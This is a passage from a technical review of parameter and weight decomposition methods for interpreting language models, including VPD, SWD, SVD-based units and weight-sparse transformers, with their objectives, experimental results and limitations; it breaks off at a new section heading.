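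Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, addressed these problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. A second network learns to predict which subcomponents matter on each input, so there is no fixed k. Random ablations test these predictions. SPD worked on toy networks, but when Bushnaq and colleagues tried it on language models, they found combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training.

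| Method | Parts | How it picks the parts that matter | Ablations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| APD | As large as the model | Gradient estimates, top k | All other parts together |
| SPD | Rank-one subcomponents | A trained network | Random and partial |
| VPD | Rank-one subcomponents | A trained network | Random and partial, plus the most damaging ones a search can find |

### How VPD works

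VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u꜀v꜀ᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c reads the direction v꜀ from its input and writes the direction u꜀ to its output, so it turns an input x into (v꜀·x)u꜀. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as in the toy example. The remainder Δ is whatever part of the matrix the subcomponents miss, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

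The causal importance network looks at the model's activations in all layers and gives every subcomponent a value g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the output, and a value of 0 means that it can be removed wholly or partly without harm. Training tests these values by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.6, it can be anything from 0.6 to 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work at any strength of Δ.

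One step of training goes as follows:

1. Run the original model on a batch of text and record its activations and output probabilities.
2. Feed the activations to the importance network to get g for every subcomponent and position.
3. Draw each r at random, rebuild the weight matrices with the resulting masks, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.
4. Adjust a second set of r values by gradient ascent to make the KL divergence as large as possible, and measure it again.
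5. Update the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the total loss.

The total loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalizes | Property it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence with random masks | Any set that includes the important subcomponents reproduces the output |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence with the worst masks found | The same property, in bad cases as well as typical ones |
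| Importance minimality | Σ gᵖ | Few subcomponents matter on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + total of gᵖ for that subcomponent over the batch) | Each subcomponent is simple |
| Remainder penalty | The squared entries of Δ | The subcomponents alone nearly add up to the weights |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At the start, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty, which makes training easier. By the end it adds about 0.4, and the penalty is closer to a count of nonzero importances.

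The frequency loss is included because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Suppose a subcomponent does one job on four tokens and another job on four different tokens, always with an importance of 1. Splitting it into one subcomponent per job leaves the importance loss unchanged, since the importances sum to 8 either way. But the frequency loss falls from 8 log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6, up to a constant factor.

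Bushnaq and colleagues recommend judging a VPD run mainly by the KL divergence under a fresh adversarial search and the number of subcomponents that matter per token. The weight of the importance loss and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning.

### Why every subset has to be removable

Subcomponents can cancel each other out, just as other units can. Suppose a decomposition splits a single weight of 2 into 2, 5 and −5, with an importance of 1 for the first part and 0 for the others. On an input of 1, removing both unimportant parts leaves the output at 2, but removing only one changes it to −3 or 7.

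With masks, the output is 2 + 5(r₂ − r₃). For random values of r, the output is right on average, but the mean squared error is about 4.2, and the worst masks give a squared error of 25. Training can reduce the error by shrinking the two parts, which removes a pair that was not in the original model. If the model instead relies on two opposing effects, both parts have to be marked as important.

The same requirement rules out decompositions that memorize the data. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training example, with only that part marked as important for the example, and reproduce every output without revealing anything about the model. For example, a weight of 1 could be split into three parts of 1, one for each of three examples, and a remainder of −2. The output is right if only the part for the current example is on. But when the masks also switch on the other parts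 and the remainder to varying degrees, the output can be anywhere from −1 to 3.

Researchers also need this requirement to combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should explain both outputs. This holds only if the extra subcomponents don't disrupt the model's output on texts where they are unimportant.

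### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which together have about 28 million weights, and left out the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 were still alive at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at a given position.

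The decomposition raised the CE loss from 2.71 to between 2.72 and 3.02, and under masking it recovered 8 to 27 percent of the pretraining compute. The best masked result came from random masks, which leave an unimportant subcomponent at half strength on average. Keeping only the roughly 205 subcomponents with nonzero importance gave a loss of 2.94 and recovered 11.8 percent of the compute. This is the fairest result to cite alongside the count of 205, and it means that the other subcomponents together still did something useful.

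The adversarial results were worse. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. For comparison, giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a KL divergence of at most 10.8. Partially removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore breaks the model.

In an odd-one-out test with example passages, the subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary and cross-layer transcoders, but only after Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. They argue this is reasonable because dropping such small values barely changes the loss.

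There is also good evidence that VPD avoids splitting. With between half and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Bushnaq and colleagues also counted how often a unit in a small decomposition had several close matches in a large one: 57 percent of ordinary transcoder latents did, but only 2.7 percent of subcomponents. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because subcomponents from different runs rarely have even one close match. Across random seeds, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's write vector and its closest match was only 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way and 0.44 for transcoders trained on the model's final output. They suggest that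 a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a diagram built from subcomponents partly depends on the random seed, as one built from autoencoder latents does.

### How much robustness to demand

A decomposition that fails under some combination of ablations isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 100 subcomponents have nothing to do with the current input, but because of superposition, half add 0.1 to the output and half subtract 0.1. With random masks, the typical error is about 0.3, but keeping every positive one and removing every negative one gives an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call these subcomponents unimportant, since the model isn't really using them.

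When a decomposition is evaluated, the search must use the same masks for every text in a batch, to stop it from exploiting this kind of noise. Noise differs from text to text, so a mask that does damage on many texts probably reveals a systematic fault in the decomposition.

They suggest judging how much robustness is enough by which ablations people would want to make. For example, someone might try to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. The decomposition is good enough for this purpose if the edited model behaves normally on other texts. By that standard, a failure after 160 steps of search may be harmless. But it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model, which was a main reason for requiring robustness.

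### Attention computations spread over several heads

Transcoders leave attention layers as they are, but VPD can decompose any weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues treat the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and do the same for the keys. One subcomponent can therefore affect several heads. If x is the stream at the position that attends and x′ is the stream at the position that receives attention, then a head's score is

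score = Σ Σ (v꜀·x)(u꜀·Ru′ₖ)(v′ₖ·x′)

The sums run over query subcomponents c and key subcomponents k. The vectors u꜀ and u′ₖ are the parts that belong to the head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. The second attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0) has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. Each score is therefore mostly a sum of 720 terms, far fewer than the 10,000 that 100 active latents at each position would give.

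One pair in this layer was important on nearly every token and contributed most to the score at short distances. Ablating its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Ablating the other query subcomponents had no visible effect. The computation behind attention to recent tokens was spread over several heads, though one showed this behaviour most strongly. Researchers usually attribute it to a single "previous token head".

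Another query subcomponent responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It interacted with one key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there", so together they detected phrases such as "it is" and "there are". However, a verb late in a passage sometimes mistakenly attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

The interactions explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, which attribution graphs with frozen attention can't do. However, Bushnaq and colleagues looked in detail at only a few behaviours in one layer of a small model.

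### The princess and her crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for new importance values for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while making "her" likely. They did this once with all the others simply removed, and once with random and adversarial masks. The two searches produced very different circuits:

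| Circuit | "her" with the others removed | "her" with the others at random strengths | "her" with the others at damaging strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents, found by simple removal | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents, found with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit has two paths. One starts at "princess", passes through the first MLP layer, and reaches "lost" through the last attention layer. It seems to carry the information that the person is female. Removing the path's last subcomponent from the original model changes the top prediction to "his". The attention on this path comes from subcomponents that are active almost everywhere, so the model moves the information as part of its usual attention to the previous token. The other path starts at "lost", detects that it is a verb, and makes a pronoun more likely.

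A circuit for "The prince lost" had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the circuit for the princess prompt. The corresponding small circuit again had six subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his", which suggests that the male pronoun is its default.

The small diagram is easy to understand and its steps are probably real, but it leaves out whatever the model does to suppress other continuations, so "her" is more likely in the circuit than in the model. The larger circuit has the same fault when the other subcomponents are absent, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 instead of 0.586. Both searches optimized for a high probability of the right word rather than agreement with the original model. Although 150 subcomponents is a small share of the almost 10,000, Bushnaq and colleagues did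 not try to explain all 150.

In the other case study, the model has to close the angle bracket in "< u , v". Attention layers 1 and 2 work partly in sequence. Layer 1 brings information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", which helps trigger a query in layer 2 for opening brackets. With layer 2's attention output subcomponents removed from that position, the model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer identifies the right kind. The probability of ">" falls from 0.547 to 0.02, and that of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279.

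This case also shows that simple removal can mislead. Ablating the layer 1 attention output subcomponents in the original model reduces the probability of ">" to 0.015. But leaving them out of the 158-subcomponent circuit, with everything else outside the circuit also removed, keeps it at about 1.000. A researcher who relied only on the second test would conclude that layer 1 was irrelevant.

### What attribution graphs leave out

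The diagrams in these case studies are attribution graphs, in which the strength of a connection is

attribution = slope × activation of the earlier subcomponent × its importance

The slope counts only direct effects, not effects that pass through other subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a graph doesn't explain how the model computes its output, because nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. The connections show how much one unit influenced another on a particular prompt, but they don't give the rule that relates the two.

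For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. It could compute ReLU(a + b), which is positive if at least one input is 1, or ReLU(a + b − 1), which is positive only if both are. When both inputs are 1, each gets an attribution of 1 in either case, so the two graphs look identical. But if we remove one input, the first neuron stays active and the second switches off.

This criticism also applies to graphs built from transcoders or neurons. Transcoders have an advantage, because with attention frozen the only missing rule is each latent's threshold. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP layer's first matrix can write to all 3,072 neurons, where it combines with other subcomponents before the nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated which subcomponents tend to push on the same neurons at the same time. In the first MLP layer, many of the strong interactions were within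 groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly all the others. This suggests that the rules may be simpler than the number of neurons implies, but the estimate is rough and doesn't identify the rules.

### Editing the model by hand

A direct way to test an explanation of some weights is to change them and see whether the model behaves as predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply make "o" more likely after every colon, since most colons aren't part of emoticons.

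They found several subcomponents in the third MLP layer that were active on the first character of an emoticon and almost nowhere else. In one, they replaced the write vector u with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o", the direction in the stream that raises this token's score. They reversed the sign because the subcomponent's reading of the stream, v·x, was negative on emoticons. The edit worked without any training.

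For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank updates to the same matrix, a common way to finetune models. With only 10 examples, the trained update changed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but caused more unwanted change in other text. With 947 examples, it was better by both measures. They also say they picked this task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it. The experiment shows that at least one subcomponent behaves as described, but not that manual edits are a good alternative to finetuning when examples are available.

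### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with VPD subcomponents, ordinary transcoders or cross-layer transcoders, and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss. VPD gave the smallest rise for a given level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or active weights. The comparison may favor VPD, because they trained it to match the model's final output but trained the transcoders to match the output of each MLP layer.

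They then trained transcoders on the final output as well. This raised the question of what input each transcoder should receive during training. It can be the stream from the original model, or the stream with the errors of earlier transcoders in it. A third option is to replace only one layer at a time. The rises in CE loss for ordinary transcoders and VPD were:

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
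|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5, with earlier errors in the stream |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2, on the original stream |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD has no advantage over transcoders that are trained the same way they are tested, but it does about equally well in every test. Transcoders trained together seem to learn to correct one another's errors, which lowers the loss but means they no longer imitate the individual layers. VPD's consistency is an advantage for circuit analysis, because an explanation of one layer shouldn't depend on errors in another.

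VPD also trained on more tokens than the transcoders, about 13 billion (400,000 steps, each with 64 texts of 512 tokens) compared with 500 million.

### Cost and larger models

VPD needs a lot of compute and many extra parameters for the size of the model. Based on the published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model itself. The subcomponents have another 121 million, to represent 28 million original weights. VPD trains on 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on, and runs the model several times at each step to find damaging masks. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network and perhaps more steps of adversarial search. They suggest decomposing only the weights that matter for a chosen kind of text, which might take much less compute.

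The first published test of VPD on larger models was unfavourable. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one matrix from each of three language models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD also splits a matrix into rank-one parts, but each latent of a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream switches one part on or off. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing both the stream and the matrix's output, so it doesn't require running the rest of the model.

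Their interpretability test was another odd-one-out test, with five passages, so guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. In the editing test, they deleted the parts that most affected one autoencoder latent and measured how specific the change was. A score of 1 means that deleting random parts would be just as specific.

| Model | Judge's accuracy, VPD | Judge's accuracy, ASPD | Editing, VPD | Editing, ASPD |
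|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were recognized at rates no better than chance, or barely better. Ignoring low importance values, which had helped in the original study, didn't change this. But Cao and colleagues ran the VPD baseline themselves, with 2 billion training tokens instead of 13 billion. They also used the same loss weights and learning rates for VPD on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say these settings need the most tuning. The results show that VPD doesn't work on larger models without further effort, but more training or tuning might make it work.

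ASPD scales better partly because it omits the losses that make the parts add up to the original weights and keep the output intact under any combination of ablations. Cao and colleagues dropped these losses after finding mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Without them, ASPD can learn parts that the model doesn't have, as a transcoder can. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder for a single matrix is a special case of ASPD.

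ASPD decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts. Some of these were checked against the known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), and some matched steps in it. One of the circuit's heads normally attends to the repeated name, which helps the model avoid predicting it. Deleting one query part and one key part from this head largely removed that attention. Other parts were broader than the known steps. For instance, one head should respond to the token after a particular name, but a part found in it responded to the token after any name.

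## Factoring weight matrices into sparse parts

VPD takes a lot of compute, largely because it has to learn which parts of the weights matter on each input. Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which Yan and colleagues introduced in August 2026, postpones that step until someone wants to study a particular task. It rewrites a weight matrix as the product of two matrices with many zeros, so that each unit has fewer connections.

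### The objective and the solver

Let h be the input to a weight matrix W, written as a row of numbers. SWD replaces the output hW with hAB, where

zᵢ = h · aᵢ

hAB = Σ zᵢbᵢ

Here aᵢ is column i of A, and bᵢ is row i of B. Unit i reads its activation zᵢ from the input through aᵢ and adds zᵢbᵢ to the output. Its connections are the nonzero entries of these two vectors. The factors solve

minimize E‖hW − hAB‖² subject to ‖A‖₀ + ‖B‖₀ ≤ K

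where K is the total number of nonzero entries allowed. Yan and colleagues express this budget as a sparsity s = 1 − K/‖W‖₀. At s = 0.5, the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as W.

If D = W − AB, the error is tr(DᵀGD), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and G = E[hᵀh] is the Gram matrix of the activations. G contains the average product of every pair of input coordinates. The solver needs no other information about the text, so a few thousand tokens can be enough.

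A small example shows why G matters. Suppose two inputs each have a weight of 1 to the same output, and the budget allows only one weight. If the first input is typically ten times as large as the second, dropping its weight causes 100 times as much squared error as dropping the second's. If the two inputs are instead always equal, a single weight of 2 on either one gives the exact output. The weights alone give no reason to prefer either input or to change the remaining weight from 1.

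Yan and colleagues took their solver from Double Sparse Factorization, a method for compressing models. The solver updates A with B fixed, then B with A fixed. Each update solves a least-squares problem, keeps the largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and then adjusts the nonzero entries. For GPT-2, the solver repeated this cycle 40 times. One factor is square and starts as the identity matrix, and the other starts as a pruned copy of W.

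The data-free version replaces G with the identity matrix, so it minimizes ‖W − AB‖² and treats all input directions as equally important. At s = 0.75, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used text. But the version that used text damaged the model's predictions less, because it used its limited capacity for input directions that occur in practice. Since the data-free version needs only the weights, researchers could apply it to every saved copy of a model to watch circuits form during training. Yan and colleagues leave this for future work.

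### The connections of one unit

Yan and colleagues' main test case is the MLP output matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which maps 3,072 neurons to the 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The matrix has 2,359,296 weights, so at s = 0.5 the factors keep 1,179,648 entries. These are spread over 768 units, the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions, for an average of 1,536 connections per unit, compared with 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 for a unit with dense read and write vectors.

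The solver's settings also determine how these connections divide. A quarter of the entries in the square factor are nonzero, so an average unit writes to 192 stream coordinates and reads from 1,344 neurons. At s = 0.75, it still writes to 192 coordinates but reads from only 576 neurons. (*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, the page for the released factors, defines s as the share of zeros across both factors. By that definition, a unit would have 1,920 connections at s = 0.5.)

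A unit that reads from 1,344 neurons is only relatively sparse, and it has too many inputs to describe by listing them. It is also active on nearly every token, because zᵢ is a weighted sum with no threshold. SWD therefore gives sparse weights but not sparse activations, whereas a transcoder latent has dense weights and is usually inactive.

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a write vector's connection to one coordinate has no particular meaning, and rotating the stream would make the sparse write vectors dense. Sparse vectors also don't guarantee sparse connections between units. If one unit writes to 192 of the 768 coordinates and a later unit reads from an unrelated 192, they share about 48, so the virtual weight between them will almost never be exactly zero.

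The number of units is also a limit, since 768 units are too few for each feature to have its own if the layer writes more than 768 features in superposition. VPD and transcoders can have more units than the stream has dimensions.

### Exact factorizations

Singular value decomposition (SVD) requires no text data or sparsity limit. It writes a weight matrix W exactly as a sum of rank-one parts, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, with mutually perpendicular read vectors and mutually perpendicular write vectors. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) uses these parts as circuit units in a method called Native Network Anatomy (NaNA). The paper calls each part a detector–effector unit because one vector detects a pattern in the input and the other affects the output.

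To find the units behind a prediction, Xue and Andrzejak score each unit by how strongly the input activates it and how much it supports the chosen token. They keep or remove the highest-scoring units and check the prediction. On the GPT-2 family, their method was orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a replacement. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) uses singular directions inside attention heads as well as MLP layers, though some of these directions are hard to interpret.

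SVD has the advantage over SWD that rotating the stream only rotates the vectors and leaves the units' activations unchanged. But singular vectors are generally dense, so each unit in the GPT-2 matrix has all 3,840 possible connections. Singular vectors must also be perpendicular, a requirement unrelated to how the model uses its weights.

Yan and colleagues used SVD as a control to check whether SWD's small circuits came from the zeros or just from rewriting the matrix as 768 units. A second control used random perpendicular write vectors and chose the read vectors so that the product matched the original matrix exactly. Both controls changed the model's CE by only a few millionths, but they needed more connections than SWD to reach the same sufficiency or necessity.

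Some of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in connections. A circuit of ten dense units has 38,400 connections and one of ten SWD units has about 15,360, even if the two work equally well. Comparing the number of units is a more demanding test. SWD needed fewer units in most cases, but SVD and the random vectors were competitive on IOI and at low necessity targets for completing Python documentation. If random directions can give a circuit with as few units as SWD does, a small number of units is weak evidence that the model uses them.

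Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, restrict only the read side, dividing a matrix's inputs into blocks, usually of 512, and applying SVD to each block. The MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 inputs, so the top two directions per block give 36 units. Each unit's score is the share of the layer's output, measured as squared length, along its write direction, minus the share along a random direction. In layer 12, the average score was 0.122, compared with 0.015 for SVD of the whole matrix.

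This comparison unfairly favours the blocks. The 36 directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 0.028. The shares of the block directions add up to about 4.4, but only because the directions overlap and their shares count the same output several times, so a set of near-duplicates would score very well. Manvi and Tajreen don't claim that people can name their units.

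### Replacing one matrix

For the main comparison, Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP output matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, with transcoders and VPD as baselines. They excluded VPD with its original objective, which trains its parts to preserve the model's final output, from the circuit tests because even after 1.6 billion tokens its cross-entropy was still too far from SWD's for a fair comparison.

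The circuit tests instead use a variant of VPD that learns to reproduce the output of the replaced matrix. Its loss has no term for random or adversarial ablations, which were the main safeguard in Bushnaq and colleagues' method. So the results are evidence about this variant and don't show that SWD gives better circuits than VPD does.

| Model | Method | Tokens used | Rise in CE |
|---|---|---|---|
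| GPT-2 Small | SWD, s = 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 Small | Transcoder, 3,072 latents | 2.0 million | 0.0005 |
| GPT-2 Small | VPD variant | 4.2 million | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SWD, s = 0.5 | 2,048 | 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Transcoder, 3,072 latents | 25.2 million | 0.0015 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | VPD variant | 16.8 million | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWD, s = 0.5 | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Transcoder, 24,576 latents | 134 million | 0.0004 |
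| Qwen3.5-27B | VPD variant | 200 million | 0.0018 |

SWD reached about the same fidelity as the transcoders with less than 1 percent of their data, counted in tokens rather than computing time. SWD is initialized from the weights it reproduces, while a transcoder is trained from scratch to approximate a linear map with thresholded latents. In Qwen3.5-27B, the VPD variant also doesn't meet the matching rule, because its CE differs from SWD's by 0.0023, more than the 0.001 allowed.

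The GPT-2 tests covered IOI, Python documentation, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. The Qwen tests omitted greater-than because those models split the answers into several tokens. On every task and model, SWD circuits needed fewer connections than the baselines to reach the same sufficiency and necessity.

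Under zero ablation, SWD at s = 0.75 needed 12,303 connections to keep the full margin on greater-than, while the smaller transcoder needed 184,320. SWD used about 16 units with 768 connections each, and the transcoder used 48 latents with 3,840 each, so the savings came from both fewer units and fewer connections per unit. But SWD raised CE by 0.0083 at this sparsity, so the two replacements didn't match in fidelity.

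High sufficiency is easy to achieve when only one matrix can be ablated, because the rest of the model keeps working. With the data-free factors, three units reached a sufficiency of 0.962 on Python documentation. These units may account for the layer's contribution to the task, or the layer may contribute little. Subtracting the empty circuit's score would distinguish the two, but Yan and colleagues' measure doesn't do this.

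The baselines also leave out the layer's own neurons. By the same count, a neuron has one connection in (its own activation) and 768 out, for a total of 769. That is half as many as an average SWD unit at s = 0.5 and almost exactly as many as one at s = 0.75, and using neurons requires no approximation. Arora and colleagues found small circuits among neurons, so a comparison with neurons would be the most useful one for deciding whether to factor the matrix.

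SWD's advantage was also smaller when the methods replaced a whole MLP layer, the task transcoders are designed for. SWD factored both matrices and kept the nonlinearity between them. It often needed fewer connections for the same necessity drop, but the transcoder was competitive on sufficiency and number of units in several comparisons.

### Replacing all 48 matrices

An error of 0.001 in one matrix is weak evidence of how well a model will work when every matrix is approximated. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with approximations, reducing the weight count from 84.9 million to 26.8 million. They then finetuned the nonzero entries and kept the others at zero.

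The baseline was a model of the same shape trained from the start with mostly zero weights, following *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). All the losses are for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages:

| Model | Tokens used | CE |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Small | – | About 3.29 |
| SWD | 4.19 million | 3.90 |
| SWD, finetuned | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse pretraining | 2.884 billion | 3.45 |

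*Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* lists a loss gap of 0.151 between the finetuned replacement and the original model, from which the original's loss can be calculated. An unrelated model card, *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, also reports a loss of roughly 3.29 for GPT-2 Small on its own sample of FineWeb-Edu. The 0.151 gap means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 14 percent lower under the finetuned replacement than under the original. Before finetuning, the gap was 0.61 and the probability was about 46 percent lower.

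Even the gap of 0.15 may understate how much the replacement differs from GPT-2. Finetuning trained the factors to predict text from FineWeb-Edu, which GPT-2 never trained on, rather than to match GPT-2's outputs. According to the same card, a model of the same size trained on FineWeb-Edu from scratch reached a loss of 3.08, so the factors could have lowered their loss partly by learning the new text. Measuring the KL divergence from GPT-2 would show how much of its behaviour they recovered.

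How SWD compares with sparse pretraining depends on the researcher's goal. SWD uses 20.6 million tokens in addition to the roughly 100 billion used to train GPT-2. The original training has to be included in the comparison if the researcher just wants a readable model of a given quality. It can be left out if they want to study an existing model, because that model is already trained and a new sparse model would not be the one they want to study.

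Yan and colleagues also evaluated the sparse model after only 2.884 billion of its 5 billion scheduled training tokens, when it had as many nonzero weights as the SWD model. A training run planned to end at that sparsity might have reached a lower loss.

In the circuit tests, the two models needed similar numbers of connections on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On IOI and Python documentation, SWD's circuits still passed, but removing the selected units from the sparse-pretrained model had almost no effect or even improved the margin. This may be because Yan and colleagues selected only MLP units in that model, while the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 consists of attention heads.

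These tests ablate all the omitted units together, so ablating random subsets of them would be a useful further check on both models.

### Can anyone read the units?

Yan and colleagues examined a circuit for the greater-than task, drawn from the MLP output matrices of all 12 layers. They ranked its 9,208 candidate units by attribution and selected the top two in each of layers 6, 8 and 10. They then used GPT-5.5 to describe each unit from the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. Four of the six descriptions concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task. The other two concerned punctuation and species names.

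This is encouraging but weak evidence. The passages came from only 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, and the published excerpts are full of material about lobsters, including carapace lengths, larvae and the species names *Homarus americanus* and *Homarus gammarus*. In such a sample, almost any unit would appear to represent measurements, dates or species. The labels have no accuracy scores, and there is no comparison with random directions, which also gave competitive circuits on some tasks. The six units ranked between 32nd and 129th overall, so the most important ones were not described.

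Two experiments tested single units by intervention. In one, Yan and colleagues used a unit's read vector to strengthen the model's preference for "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The margin between the two words rose by 0.216 from 3.26, with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. Compared with other edits that changed the margin by a similar amount, this one had fewer side effects than an edit based on a random unit or a small trained update, but more than one based on the prompt's activation.

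The other experiment concerned attention, where a head's score splits into a sum over pairs of query and key units, as with VPD. In one head of layer 9, ablating a single query unit moved most of the attention to the first word of the prompt. Yan and colleagues picked this case as the clearest of 2,160 combinations of prompt, head and pair, so such units exist but may not be common.

Whether a unit can be interpreted on its own also depends on which matrix it comes from. Units in an MLP layer's output matrix add their vectors to the residual stream. In layer 8, these contributions were nearly uncorrelated across tokens except for a few pairs, where the strongest correlation was 0.345. Units in the input matrix combine before the nonlinearity, so each unit's effect depends on which others are active.

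Yan and colleagues measured how much the effects of 128 of the strongest input units depend on one another by removing each unit alone and each pair together. The part of a pair's effect that the separate effects didn't explain averaged 9 percent of the size of a typical single effect, and was at most 22 percent. But each unit has 127 partners, so if the units have similar effects and their interactions point in unrelated directions, one unit's interactions add up to about 1.05 times its own effect. Yan and colleagues therefore warn against treating every unit as independent or monosemantic, and recommend examining some input units together with their strongest partners.

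## Training transformers with mostly zero weights

Yan and colleagues looked for sparse factors in a model trained without a limit on its connections. The alternative is to limit connections during training, so that every neuron ends up with only a few. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most of these had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

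### Keeping only the largest weights

At each training step, the optimizer, a variant of Adam, first updates all the weights as usual. The training procedure then sets all entries in each matrix to zero except those with the largest absolute values. Every matrix keeps the same share of its entries, and this share falls steadily from 100 percent to the target over the first half of training.

A removed connection can return because the optimizer still computes updates for weights that are zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.90, 0.05, 0 and 0, and only two can be nonzero. The next update changes them to 0.91, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01. The two largest in magnitude, 0.91 and 0.04, stay, and the other two are set to zero. But a removed weight starts from zero at every step, so to return it must exceed the smallest kept weight in magnitude after a single update.

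The learning rate also has to rise as the weights become sparser. The OpenAI team multiplied it by 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights, so going from a dense model to one nonzero weight in 1,000 raises this factor about 32-fold. Without this change, removing the weights gradually had no benefit.

Activations are sparse too, but only mildly. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Making them much sparser gave a worse trade-off between prediction error and circuit size.

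Sparse weights also give the residual stream meaningful axes. Rotating the stream, which is harmless in a dense model, would fill a sparse model's matrices with nonzero weights. Training therefore favours particular axes, so a single coordinate, called a channel, can serve as a unit.

The model keeps one dense part, a table that adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Because of this table, the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

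### Learning which units to keep

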